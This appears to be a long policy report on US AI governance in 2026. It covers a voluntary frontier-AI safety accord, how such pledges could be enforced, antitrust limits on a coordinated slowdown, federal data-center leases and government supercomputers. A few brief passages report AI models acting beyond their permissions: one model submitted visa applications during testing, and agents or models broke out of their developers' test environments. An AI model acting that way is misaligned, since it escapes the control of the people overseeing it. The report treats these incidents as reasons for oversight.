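Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. The companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

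The signers wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would carry out the steps whether or not the law required it. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, seemed more content to go no further than the accord.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) thought the accord was in many ways a positive step but left other questions open. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. He may well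 be right about the race, since a company with excellent internal controls still loses customers if it delays a release and its rival doesn't.

### Who is checking

Trump said at the signing that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He doesn't seem to have announced one under that description, but five days later he created the Super Intelligence Force, which appears to have taken over the job. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) says the group has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) counts the 120 days from October 15, when the group adopted its charter, which makes the report due in mid-February 2027.

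A working group within the Force handles the accord. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, named Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross as the group's two leaders. Clayton has since temporarily taken over Cairncross's job, so he now leads the group alone unless someone else has joined.

Emil Michael, a vice chair of the Force, is building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Michael is also the Pentagon official who wrote the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, so Anthropic might reasonably hesitate to report such incidents to him.

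The Force's first action concerned Anthropic too. A State Department spokesman said that one of the company's models had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The Force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. They didn't name a penalty, and they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, on October 15.

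The accord had no dates in it until December 3, when the companies and the Force agreed on some. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", and the dates don't change that. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has agreed to do:

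- By December 31, 2026, form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

It is a little odd that the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards, and the first board meeting may take place when there is almost nothing to review. But an auditor hired early can point out what is missing before the company settles its standards. The bigger problem is that the standards are internal. If each company writes its own, a company with low standards could pass its audit more easily than one with high standards.

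The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. As of December 6, none of the six companies seems to have publicly named its auditor, and the accord had produced nothing public except its text and the list of deadlines, which the White House posted on X.

The accord also doesn't define who may be an auditor or what "independent" means. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helped design a company's controls and then judges whether they work. A company could also give its auditor a very narrow task, get a favorable report and let customers think it covers everything. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits, so she would gain from strict rules about who is qualified, but her examples are convincing anyway. Accountants who audit listed companies face the same conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them, so American law restricts what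 else they can sell to those companies and has a regulator inspect their work. AI auditors have no equivalent regulator.

### The two sets of pledges side by side

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 by July 2024 | 6 |
| Content | Eight promises on safety, security and public trust | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Model weights | A separate promise to protect them | No specific promise |
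| Outside checks | Outsiders test models | An auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Reports to the public | On models' abilities, limits and safety tests | None required |
| Government oversight | None set up | A working group of the Super Intelligence Force |
| Dates | None for finishing | December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 |
| Relation to law | Last until regulation covers the same issues | Signers accept that the steps may become law |
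| Penalty | None | None |

All of the six companies in the accord except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. The accord addresses the worst flaw of those commitments by having someone outside the company do the checking, but it calls for less openness. Wang and her colleagues could score the 2023 commitments only because companies had published a good deal about their models. Anyone who tries to score the accord in 2027 may find little public information beyond the name of an auditor.

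### How a pledge can become enforceable

A company can still be taken to court for breaking a voluntary promise. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their choices. For example, the FTC could bring a case against a developer that falsely told customers an independent auditor had examined its controls.

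The FTC has enforced companies' privacy promises. In 2011, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its promises to users, and accepted an order on its future conduct. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order. This delay is typical because the FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive promise, only for breaking the resulting order.

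Vague promises are hard to enforce this way because it would be difficult to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". The December deadlines made the accord easier to enforce, even though they are voluntary, because it would be fairly easy to prove that a company had no auditor on January 1. A company that changes its mind can mostly protect itself by announcing that it no longer follows the accord, since it is then not misleading anyone.

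Enforcing the pledges also requires someone to sue. Duball pointed out that when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with the misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is another vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he would be suing companies over promises that his own group helped arrange. State attorneys general, who don't work for Trump, can sue under similar state laws. Investors might also be able to sue. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and a false statement to shareholders about safety audits could be securities fraud.

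Contracts offer a more direct means of enforcement. A bank that buys access to a model could require the developer to keep an independent auditor and hand over the full report. If the developer failed to do so, the bank could cancel or claim damages without proving that anyone had been misled. Federal agencies could put the same clause in their own purchase contracts. The accord itself probably isn't a contract, since the government promised the companies nothing in return.

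The third route is an act of Congress, which would be harder to undo than an executive order. Biden's executive order of October 2023 made part of the 2023 commitments compulsory for the most powerful models, but Trump revoked it.

California went further in 2025 with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for breaking the promises it makes there. This is quite a good model for the accord, but a company that faces fines for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. A law based on the accord would therefore need some minimum standards that the companies didn't write.

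Congress seems unlikely to pass one soon. Duball described Congress as at an impasse, with Trump opposed to new AI legislation. Duball also reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered an earlier House task force's proposals "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to create their own standards body, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers (Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The idea goes back to a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a broker it expels can't simply keep operating. Without a similar law, a developer could leave the new body if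 it disliked a test result.

### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Companies that make a promise together, rather than separately, may violate antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. An agreement to improve products more slowly might count as one.

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Hassabis all publicly responded favorably the same day. Altman said OpenAI would match a commitment Anthropic had made on outside evaluators, according to Constantin (2026), *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

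Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers will get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

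The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. For instance, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28. Under the plaintiffs' theory, that would be lawful if it was OpenAI's own decision. They also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

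The plaintiffs' biggest difficulty may be proving that there was an agreement. Rivals may hold the same opinion, and even act alike, without having agreed to anything. Stan (2026) observed in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that much of the evidence consists of public statements. The plaintiffs can answer that Amodei made an offer and the others publicly accepted it. They also have to show harm, but there can't have been much of a slowdown six days after the essay.

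The AI companies can't defend a proven agreement simply by saying it was for safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The justices held that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and that a private group couldn't decide otherwise for its own industry. The AI companies' case is more sympathetic, because a slowdown might prevent harm to people who never bought their products, but the same objection applies.

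The damages could be large. Suppose a court found that an illegal slowdown had cost ten million subscribers $1 a month each (both numbers are invented). That comes to $120 million over a year, and because antitrust law triples damages, the companies would owe $360 million.

In his essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between developers, and he asked for an antitrust waiver. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. By September 15, OpenAI was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

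The two men may both be right, because they were talking about somewhat different things. If OpenAI tells Anthropic how its agents escaped from a test environment, and the two design a better one, customers lose nothing and the legal risk is low. But if they agree not to train larger models before June, they are restricting what they sell. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) is much more suspicious and calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". An exemption could be abused, for example if the largest developers used it to agree on safety standards that only they could afford to meet.

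A waiver from the administration would also leave companies open to private lawsuits, such as one brought by four subscribers. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but only Congress can take away the subscribers' right to do so. Congress has already limited that right in some cases. Companies that register a joint research venture with the government face ordinary damages instead of triple damages, and the Defense Production Act gives companies a defense for certain agreements that the government sponsors and supervises.

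The signers of the September accord agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump's signature doesn't exempt those meetings from antitrust law. But the accord's four steps don't commit anyone to slow down, and comparing methods for monitoring a model is usually lawful. The antitrust risk would grow if the companies used the meetings to agree on limits to what they build.

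They could avoid most of that risk if the government set the limits, since a company that obeys a regulation isn't conspiring with its rivals. But Trump said on the day he signed the accord that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

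## Leasing federal land for AI data centers

Companies got little in return for their safety pledges in 2023 and 2026. Land gives the government something to trade, and it can write its terms into a lease that is enforceable in court. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to lease sites for AI data centers on conditions that included tests of the models and protection for their weights. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 but kept offering the land. The Energy Department has since picked companies to build at three of its nuclear sites, and OpenAI has agreed to rent about 8 gigawatts of capacity at the largest project.

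### Why a developer would want a federal site

A data center campus that uses a gigawatt of electricity needs hundreds of acres, a strong connection to the grid and neighbors who will tolerate it. The Energy Department has plenty of land, including 890 square miles at its Idaho site. Its former uranium enrichment plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio, used enormous amounts of electricity for decades, so large transmission lines already run there. Paducah also has water and fiber-optic connections, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

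The administration also hopes to overcome growing local opposition to data centers by using federal land, according to *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), an item in a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Counties generally have less say over federal property than over private land.

Weapons sites have guards and controlled entrances, which make it harder to walk in and steal a drive. They do much less against a hacker or a bribed employee.

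The advantages vary a lot from site to site. The law firm Hogan Lovells warned bidders in its guide, *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, that the department was offering land in Idaho but no access to its own power network, water rights or fiber. Companies also take the land "as is", which matters at sites that handled uranium and plutonium for half a century. The department expects to spend about $17 billion cleaning up Paducah and to finish in 2065.

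Building on federal land doesn't always make permitting faster. Leasing the land is a federal decision, so it normally requires an environmental review that a project on private land may avoid. The Department of Energy said it would liberally use categorical exclusions, short reviews for types of projects that usually do little environmental harm. State rules still apply. Kentucky's utility regulator must approve the power contract for Paducah, and Ohio's environmental agency reportedly found a water-quality application for the Portsmouth project incomplete in July 2026.

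### How many chips a gigawatt can run

A gigawatt can supply about 750,000 homes, by the utility industry's rule of thumb, which the Associated Press cited in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). To convert it into chips, take Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 AI chips that draws roughly 140 kilowatts. Suppose cooling and electrical losses add 20% to what the cabinets use. One gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so it can run

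1,000,000 ÷ 1.2 ÷ 140 × 72 ≈ 430,000 chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a similar ratio in 2025 when he equated 10 gigawatts with four to five million chips. At full theoretical speed, 430,000 of these chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a day. Biden's 2023 order used that number of operations as the threshold for reporting large training runs.

The number of chips a gigawatt can run falls with each new generation, because newer chips tend to draw more electricity, though they also do more work with it. Companies also count gigawatts differently. OpenAI's 8 gigawatts at Portsmouth cover only the computing equipment, not the cooling, so they would run about 4.1 million of the same chips. The campus won't be complete until 2032, so most of the chips it will hold don't exist yet.

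### Biden's conditions

*Executive Order 14141* (2025), which President Biden signed six days before leaving office, directed the defense and energy secretaries to find at least three sites each, if possible, for "frontier AI data centers". These could train a model that roughly matches or beats the best of its time. Companies would lease the land but own their buildings and equipment, and the order listed terms for the leases.

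Under one term, companies would have to follow federal security standards for protecting everything at the site, including model weights, against hackers, intruders and tampering with supplies. The AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) would help choose the standards. Companies would also have to report who was investing in the site and in the models running there, and limit the involvement of anyone the secretaries considered a security risk.

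Another term required whoever owned or operated the data center to sign a testing agreement with the institute. The agreement would cover any model developed, modified, run or stored at the site, even if its developer never planned to release it. That appears broader than CAISI's agreements with developers. But the order gave the institute no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model that did badly in testing.

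The electricity condition was probably the hardest to meet. Companies had to obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour, from sources that could deliver it there. A company couldn't run on gas at night and make up for it by buying extra solar power at noon. Nuclear, geothermal, wind and solar all counted as clean, but gas counted only if the plant captured and permanently stored at least 90% of its carbon dioxide.

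Companies also had to pay fair market rent and cover the cost of environmental reviews, new transmission lines and the eventual removal of the buildings. Other terms required them to offer the government their models for national security work, buy a share of American-made chips or plan to qualify them, and plan how to rent spare computing power to startups.

Each secretary could leave out any of these conditions that he or she didn't think served national security or the public interest. No company ever signed a lease under them. The order called for winning bidders to be chosen by June 30, 2025, construction to start by January 2026 and full operation by the end of 2027. Trump's officials let the first deadlines pass. The projects they have chosen don't have to meet Biden's conditions, but none is due to open before 2028.

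### What Trump's order changed

Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on July 23, 2025. It revoked Biden's order, including all of its conditions on leases. The new order still opens federal land to private data centers and directs the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to make sites available.

Most of the order is about speed and money. A "data center project" is one that adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand for AI, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). By the arithmetic above, that is enough for about 43,000 chips. A project qualifies for help if it meets any one of four tests:

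- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million;
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand;
- it protects national security;
- the defense, interior, commerce or energy secretary designates it.

Factories and power equipment that supply data centers can also qualify. Projects do not have to be on federal land, and a large project can qualify without showing how its tenants test their models or guard their weights.

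The order directs Commerce to offer qualifying projects financial support, which may include loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives. Projects can also join FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates the agencies reviewing a large project and publishes a timetable for them. *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, an article in the trade publication Data Center Frontier, notes that the program doesn't waive environmental law. The Portsmouth project joined in June 2026, with a target of finishing key parts of the review by late December.

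| | Biden's EO 14141 | Trump's EO 14318 |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No condition |
| Protection of weights | Federal security standards | No condition |
| Electricity | New clean power, matched hour by hour | Help for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment |
| Costs | The company pays all of them | Federal financial support possible |
| Spare computing power | A plan to rent it to startups | No condition |

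In practice the Energy Department has kept Biden's rule that companies pay for their own projects, since its calls for proposals offer no funding. Bidders in Idaho could apply separately for federal loans without affecting their chances of a lease, according to McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) in *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*.

### From 16 sites to four

In April 2025, before offering any land, the Energy Department issued a request for information in which it listed 16 candidate sites and asked companies what they would want. On July 24, the day after Trump signed his order, Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose four of the sites. Nextgov's *Energy announces first 4 AI data center sites on federal lands* reported that the department picked them partly for their existing infrastructure.

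The Department of Energy then issued four separate calls for proposals. Each allowed a company to propose a data center together with its power supply, a data center with a power plant to follow, or a power project alone. *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, a guide from another law firm, Perkins Coie, compared the four calls.

| Site | Land on offer | Call published | Result |
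|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | About 44,000 acres | September 8, 2025 | No winner apparently announced |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | About 245 acres | September 30, 2025 | Department declined the bids in August 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 3,103 acres, of which it expected to lease up to 450 | September 30, 2025 | Amentum chosen to negotiate |
| Paducah, Kentucky | About 785 acres | November 4, 2025 | Brookfield and NextEra chosen |

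The department judges bids on three main criteria: technological readiness (whether the equipment exists and works), financial viability (whether the bidder can pay for the project without federal money), and whether the bidder has a realistic plan for getting its permits. The first criterion counts against a bidder relying on a reactor that nobody has built. Bidders also had to give an "aggressive, yet achievable" schedule. The department expected 6 to 18 months of preparation and one or two years of construction, so a data center should open 1.5 to 3.5 years after work begins.

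The calls favored new energy technology, especially nuclear and geothermal power. So far gas has done better, because companies can build a gas plant much sooner than a reactor. At Paducah, NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries for a 1.8-gigawatt campus that the investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate. The gas plant would have only about 11% more capacity than the campus needs, so the promised surplus for the regional grid could disappear whenever a large turbine needed repairs. The project should cost more than $100 billion and finish in 2031. The announcement named no AI developer as a tenant.

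The Department of Energy received proposals for Oak Ridge by its December 2025 deadline but turned them down for the time being, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. A spokesman said the department would focus on completing leases at Paducah and Portsmouth, and gave no other reason.

Portsmouth was not one of the four sites Wright chose in 2025. SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank, announced its project there in March 2026. It is leasing federal land and has promised to help fund the cleanup, according to the Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026), which mentions no competition for the lease. In December 2025, the department told a National Academies audience that it was committed to a competitive process at all four chosen sites (Akers, *Updates on AI/Data Centers and Advanced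 Reactors*, 2025). If Portsmouth had no such process, officials missed their easiest chance to compare bidders' security plans for what is by far the largest project.

### Savannah River

NNSA is the landlord at Savannah River, where the government once made plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons. The agency also helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier.

NNSA's call invited projects of up to several gigawatts, mainly for commercial AI. NNSA's *Request for Proposals*, which summarizes the call's files, gives lease terms of up to 50 years. Bidders had to propose a rent, justify it and pay for an appraisal. They also had to post a bond to cover the cost of removing the buildings, so that the government wouldn't be left with an abandoned data center if the tenant went bankrupt.

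NNSA would not consider a data center without new power generation because the site's own supply was too small. The site has a 20-megawatt plant that burns wood and other plant matter, and two 75-megawatt solar farms were planned there. Together they could produce 170 megawatts in bright sunshine, about a sixth of what a one-gigawatt data center needs. A tenant could buy power from the grid until the new generation was running, and didn't have to buy from a new reactor on the site.

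Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle attended an information day for bidders on December 9, 2025. NNSA had first asked for proposals by December 5 but moved the deadline to January 9, 2026.

On July 20, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that it had chosen Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease in phases. Amentum proposes a one-gigawatt data center, enough for about 430,000 chips, and roughly 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, using natural gas at first and nuclear power later. NNSA stressed that this was not a final award. Amentum still has to agree on terms, get permits and pass safety and security evaluations.

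Amentum has long worked for the Energy Department, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA picks Amentum to potentially develop Savannah River data center*. In June it won a contract to help design a tritium facility at Savannah River (Amentum, 2026). It therefore knows the site's rules and hazards, which probably helped it on the permitting criterion. But Amentum doesn't train frontier models, and the data center announcement didn't name a company that would use the chips, so NNSA may negotiate without knowing whose models will run there.

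Security played a limited part in choosing a bidder. Bidders had to be American companies with majority American ownership, and NNSA would review them for foreign influence. Data center staff would need badges to enter the site but not security clearances. The forms also covered safety, meaning injuries to workers on earlier construction projects. Neither the three main criteria nor the announcement of Amentum's selection mentions testing AI models or protecting their weights.

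The ownership rule also seems to vary by site. SB Energy would have had difficulty passing the ownership test at Savannah River because its parent is Japanese, but it holds the lease at Portsmouth, where its tenant will train frontier models.

### OpenAI at Portsmouth

No frontier developer leases land directly from the Energy Department under these projects, as far as the public announcements show. OpenAI comes closest: OpenAI (2026) announced on August 17 that it would rent about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at Portsmouth for 20 years to train frontier models and serve its customers. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, and Nvidia will supply all the AI chips.

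Nvidia has also agreed to cover part of the owners' losses if OpenAI stops paying rent or goes bankrupt. Nvidia could pay up to $105 billion, though OpenAI would have to repay whatever Nvidia paid. The guarantee, which comes from Nvidia rather than the government, helps SB Energy borrow because banks would otherwise depend on a single tenant's ability to pay rent until the 2050s.

Most of the project's land is private. The first phase of construction uses 189 acres of the Energy Department's site, while the wider project includes about 2,700 acres of private land next to it. The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028 and can largely use existing power lines. After that, the project needs new gas plants and about 50 miles of new high-voltage line.

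OpenAI promised to put $40 million into a community fund for the project and publish a yearly report on local hiring, water and energy use. SB Energy will pay for the grid upgrades so that other electricity customers don't have to. The promises don't cover testing models trained at Portsmouth or guarding their weights. OpenAI does have a testing agreement with CAISI, but it is separate from the lease, and OpenAI can presumably leave it while staying at Portsmouth.

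### Should leases carry safety conditions?

A lease is a fairly good place for a security requirement. Thick walls, separate networks and careful checks on equipment are much cheaper to include in a new building than to add to a running one. A lease also lasts longer than a pledge or a president's term. Companies can build elsewhere, so attaching conditions to the use of public land is less coercive than threatening a company's existing business, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

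Lease conditions could also cover models that developers use only internally, as Biden's conditions would have. That coverage would have been useful in 2026, when models broke out of tests run by their own developers.

The usual objection to adding safety conditions to federal leases is that developers would build on private land in Texas or abroad instead, and the conditions would then protect nobody. The federal terms are already demanding without them. The law firm Perkins Coie doubted whether companies would find the terms commercially acceptable. The Department of Energy expected to choose a winner for its Idaho site, which offered the most land, by December 19, 2025, but still seems not to have announced one.

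The strength of this objection depends on how much the condition costs and how much time the federal site saves. On a $100 billion campus like the one at Paducah, security requirements that added 1% would cost $1 billion. If the owner borrowed at 8% (both percentages are invented), each month of delay near the end of construction would cost about $670 million in interest, so the extra security would cost as much as a six-week delay. The company would still save money if the federal site got the campus running three months sooner than a private one, but not if the environmental review used up those three months.

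The government seems to have some room to ask for more. It received bids at Oak Ridge and turned them down. At Portsmouth, SB Energy agreed to help pay for cleaning up pollution it didn't cause. A promise to let CAISI test models would require little change from OpenAI, which already does so. But nobody has tried a lease with safety conditions, so this is a guess about how companies would react.

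Biden's clean power rule would probably have driven away far more projects than his safety terms. The projects at Paducah and Portsmouth both depend on gas, and the one at Savannah River would start with it. All three would have needed a different power supply unless they captured almost all their carbon dioxide. The rule had good environmental reasons behind it, but it was combined with the testing requirement, so companies had to accept both or neither. An administration that mainly wanted secure data centers could ask for the security and testing terms alone.

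Biden's testing agreement also left a gap because it applied only to the data center's owner or operator. At Portsmouth that would be SB Energy, which has no frontier models to test. OpenAI, which has them, would only be a customer, so the lease would have to require SB Energy to put the same terms into its contract with OpenAI.

A more serious concern for developers is that Biden's order also required companies on federal land to help advance the use of AI for military and intelligence work. Since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a developer that wants to limit how the military uses its models could reasonably fear that a future secretary would use the lease as leverage. Limiting the lease to a fixed list of security and testing duties, with no terms on how the government may use the models, would reduce that risk.

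If eviction were the only penalty, officials would rarely use it, because shutting down a campus with hundreds of thousands of chips would hurt the company's customers and perhaps the government itself. Smaller penalties, such as higher rent until the company fixed a security problem, would be more credible. The security standards would also have to change over a 50-year lease, since nobody today can write a useful list of defenses for a data center in the 2070s.

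Even a well-written lease would cover only part of the industry. Of the leading developers, only OpenAI has announced plans to use one of these sites, and much of that campus is on private land. If the lease's conditions applied only on federal land, OpenAI could keep its most sensitive work in a building on the private land.

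## Federal supercomputers and secure computing for running companies' models

OpenAI will train models at Portsmouth on a company's computers located partly on federal land. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, OpenAI supplied a model for a computer the government owns. Agencies need computers like the one at Los Alamos because they can't send nuclear or intelligence secrets to a company's ordinary servers. By 2026 the intelligence agencies were running short of such computers.

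### OpenAI's o3 on the Venado supercomputer

Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Venado at Los Alamos in 2024 with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which each combine an ordinary processor with an AI chip. Scientists used it in its first year for open research on subjects such as new materials and the power grid. The lab then moved it to a classified network, and by August 28, 2025 it was running o3, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step before it answers, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Researchers at all three nuclear weapons labs share the machine for work that includes studying how plutonium ages.

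OpenAI had agreed to this on January 30, ten days after Trump took office. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that the company presented the deal as part of an effort to work with the new administration. Microsoft, then OpenAI's preferred computing supplier, helped install the model. Neither OpenAI nor the lab announced a price.

The lab controls the machine, and a contractor, Triad National Security, manages the lab for NNSA. OpenAI kept some influence over how the labs use its model. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security and said that its researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety. It did not say who would carry out the review or whether a use could be refused. A year later, the Pentagon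 and Anthropic had a dispute over almost the same question.

OpenAI also had to trust the lab with o3's weights, since a model can't run on an isolated network unless its weights are on that network. The risk was probably small, because weapons labs guard their classified networks closely.

Getting from the agreement to a working model took seven months. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, so o3 was no longer its newest model when Los Alamos announced it. The supercomputer already existed, so a shortage of chips can't explain the delay, but moving the machine to the classified network and getting security approval may explain much of it.

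A Vox reporter who visited Los Alamos in spring 2026 found that AI tools were already changing how scientists there worked. Outsiders can't easily tell how much o3 itself contributed, because so much of the work is secret.

### The Genesis Mission and its partners

The Genesis Mission, which Trump created in November 2025, is meant to do something similar for all of science. The Department of Energy plans to connect supercomputers, laboratories, AI models and scientific data on one platform, and to double the productivity of American research within a decade. A fusion team, for example, could ask a model for a reactor design, simulate it on a supercomputer, and use the results to improve the next design.

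On December 18, 2025, the department announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organizations. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, the five developers that now have testing agreements with CAISI. Meta, which has no such agreement, was not included. OpenAI told FedScoop that it wanted more researchers to use frontier models.

The Department of Energy did not hold a competition for these agreements. According to its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), the signers had either answered a public request for information or already had projects with the department or its labs. This is a fairly open way to choose partners for agreements that only express interest, but it would be a poor way to decide who gets to use a scarce machine, because it doesn't rank the candidates. The department also promised that the mission's products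 would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning that they wouldn't depend on one company's chips.

The mission's broader consortium had more than 340 members by July 2026, including 157 companies and 142 universities, according to Burt (2026) in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, put federal commitments to the mission at more than $5 billion. Some scientists worry about where that money comes from. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the mission, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

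Companies are also contributing to the Genesis Mission, mostly in kind. In October 2026, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). A credit lets a researcher use a company's computers or models up to a certain value. The company sets the prices, so $200 million in credits may cost OpenAI much less than that to provide.

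The companies also hope to earn money from the arrangement later. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) quotes an executive at the consulting firm Thoughtworks who described it as an investment after which "the revenue will flow". A lab that spends three years building its software around one company's model will find it expensive to switch when the free credits run out. The researchers still get tools they couldn't otherwise afford, so the trade is reasonable if they know about that expense in advance and keep their data in a form that other models can use.

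Anthropic was among the October donors, although the Pentagon was still excluding it as a supply-chain risk.

### New machines that companies help pay for

The Energy Department used to pay for its supercomputers itself. In October 2025 it announced several that would instead involve "shared investments and shared computing power", according to its announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025).

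| Machine | Laboratory | Main partners | What the partners announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | Argonne, Illinois | Nvidia, Oracle | 10,000 Blackwell chips, delivery in 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 100,000 Blackwell chips |
| Lux | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | AMD, HPE, Oracle | About three times the AI capacity of current supercomputers |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | Delivery in 2028, ready for use in 2029 |

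The Department of Energy hosts the Lux and Discovery supercomputers, the companies provide the equipment and capital, and both sides use the computing power, an official told Reuters (*US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership*, The Star, 2025). AMD put the combined public and private investment at $1 billion (*AMD’s AI Chips to Power Supercomputers at Energy Department Lab*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). The department did not announce how the computing time would be divided or what the companies may use their share for.

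That fraction matters much more on these machines than it would have on Venado. Biden's 2023 order set the threshold for large training runs at 10²⁶ operations. If each of Venado's 2,560 chips can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the whole machine would need 15 months at full theoretical speed to reach that threshold. Solstice could reach it in about five days. A company with half of Solstice could therefore train a model at that threshold in a few weeks, even at realistic speeds.

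Solstice is far from complete. Marshall (2025) reported in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* that the smaller Equinox would arrive in the first half of 2026. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* page still describes both machines as in the early stages of development.

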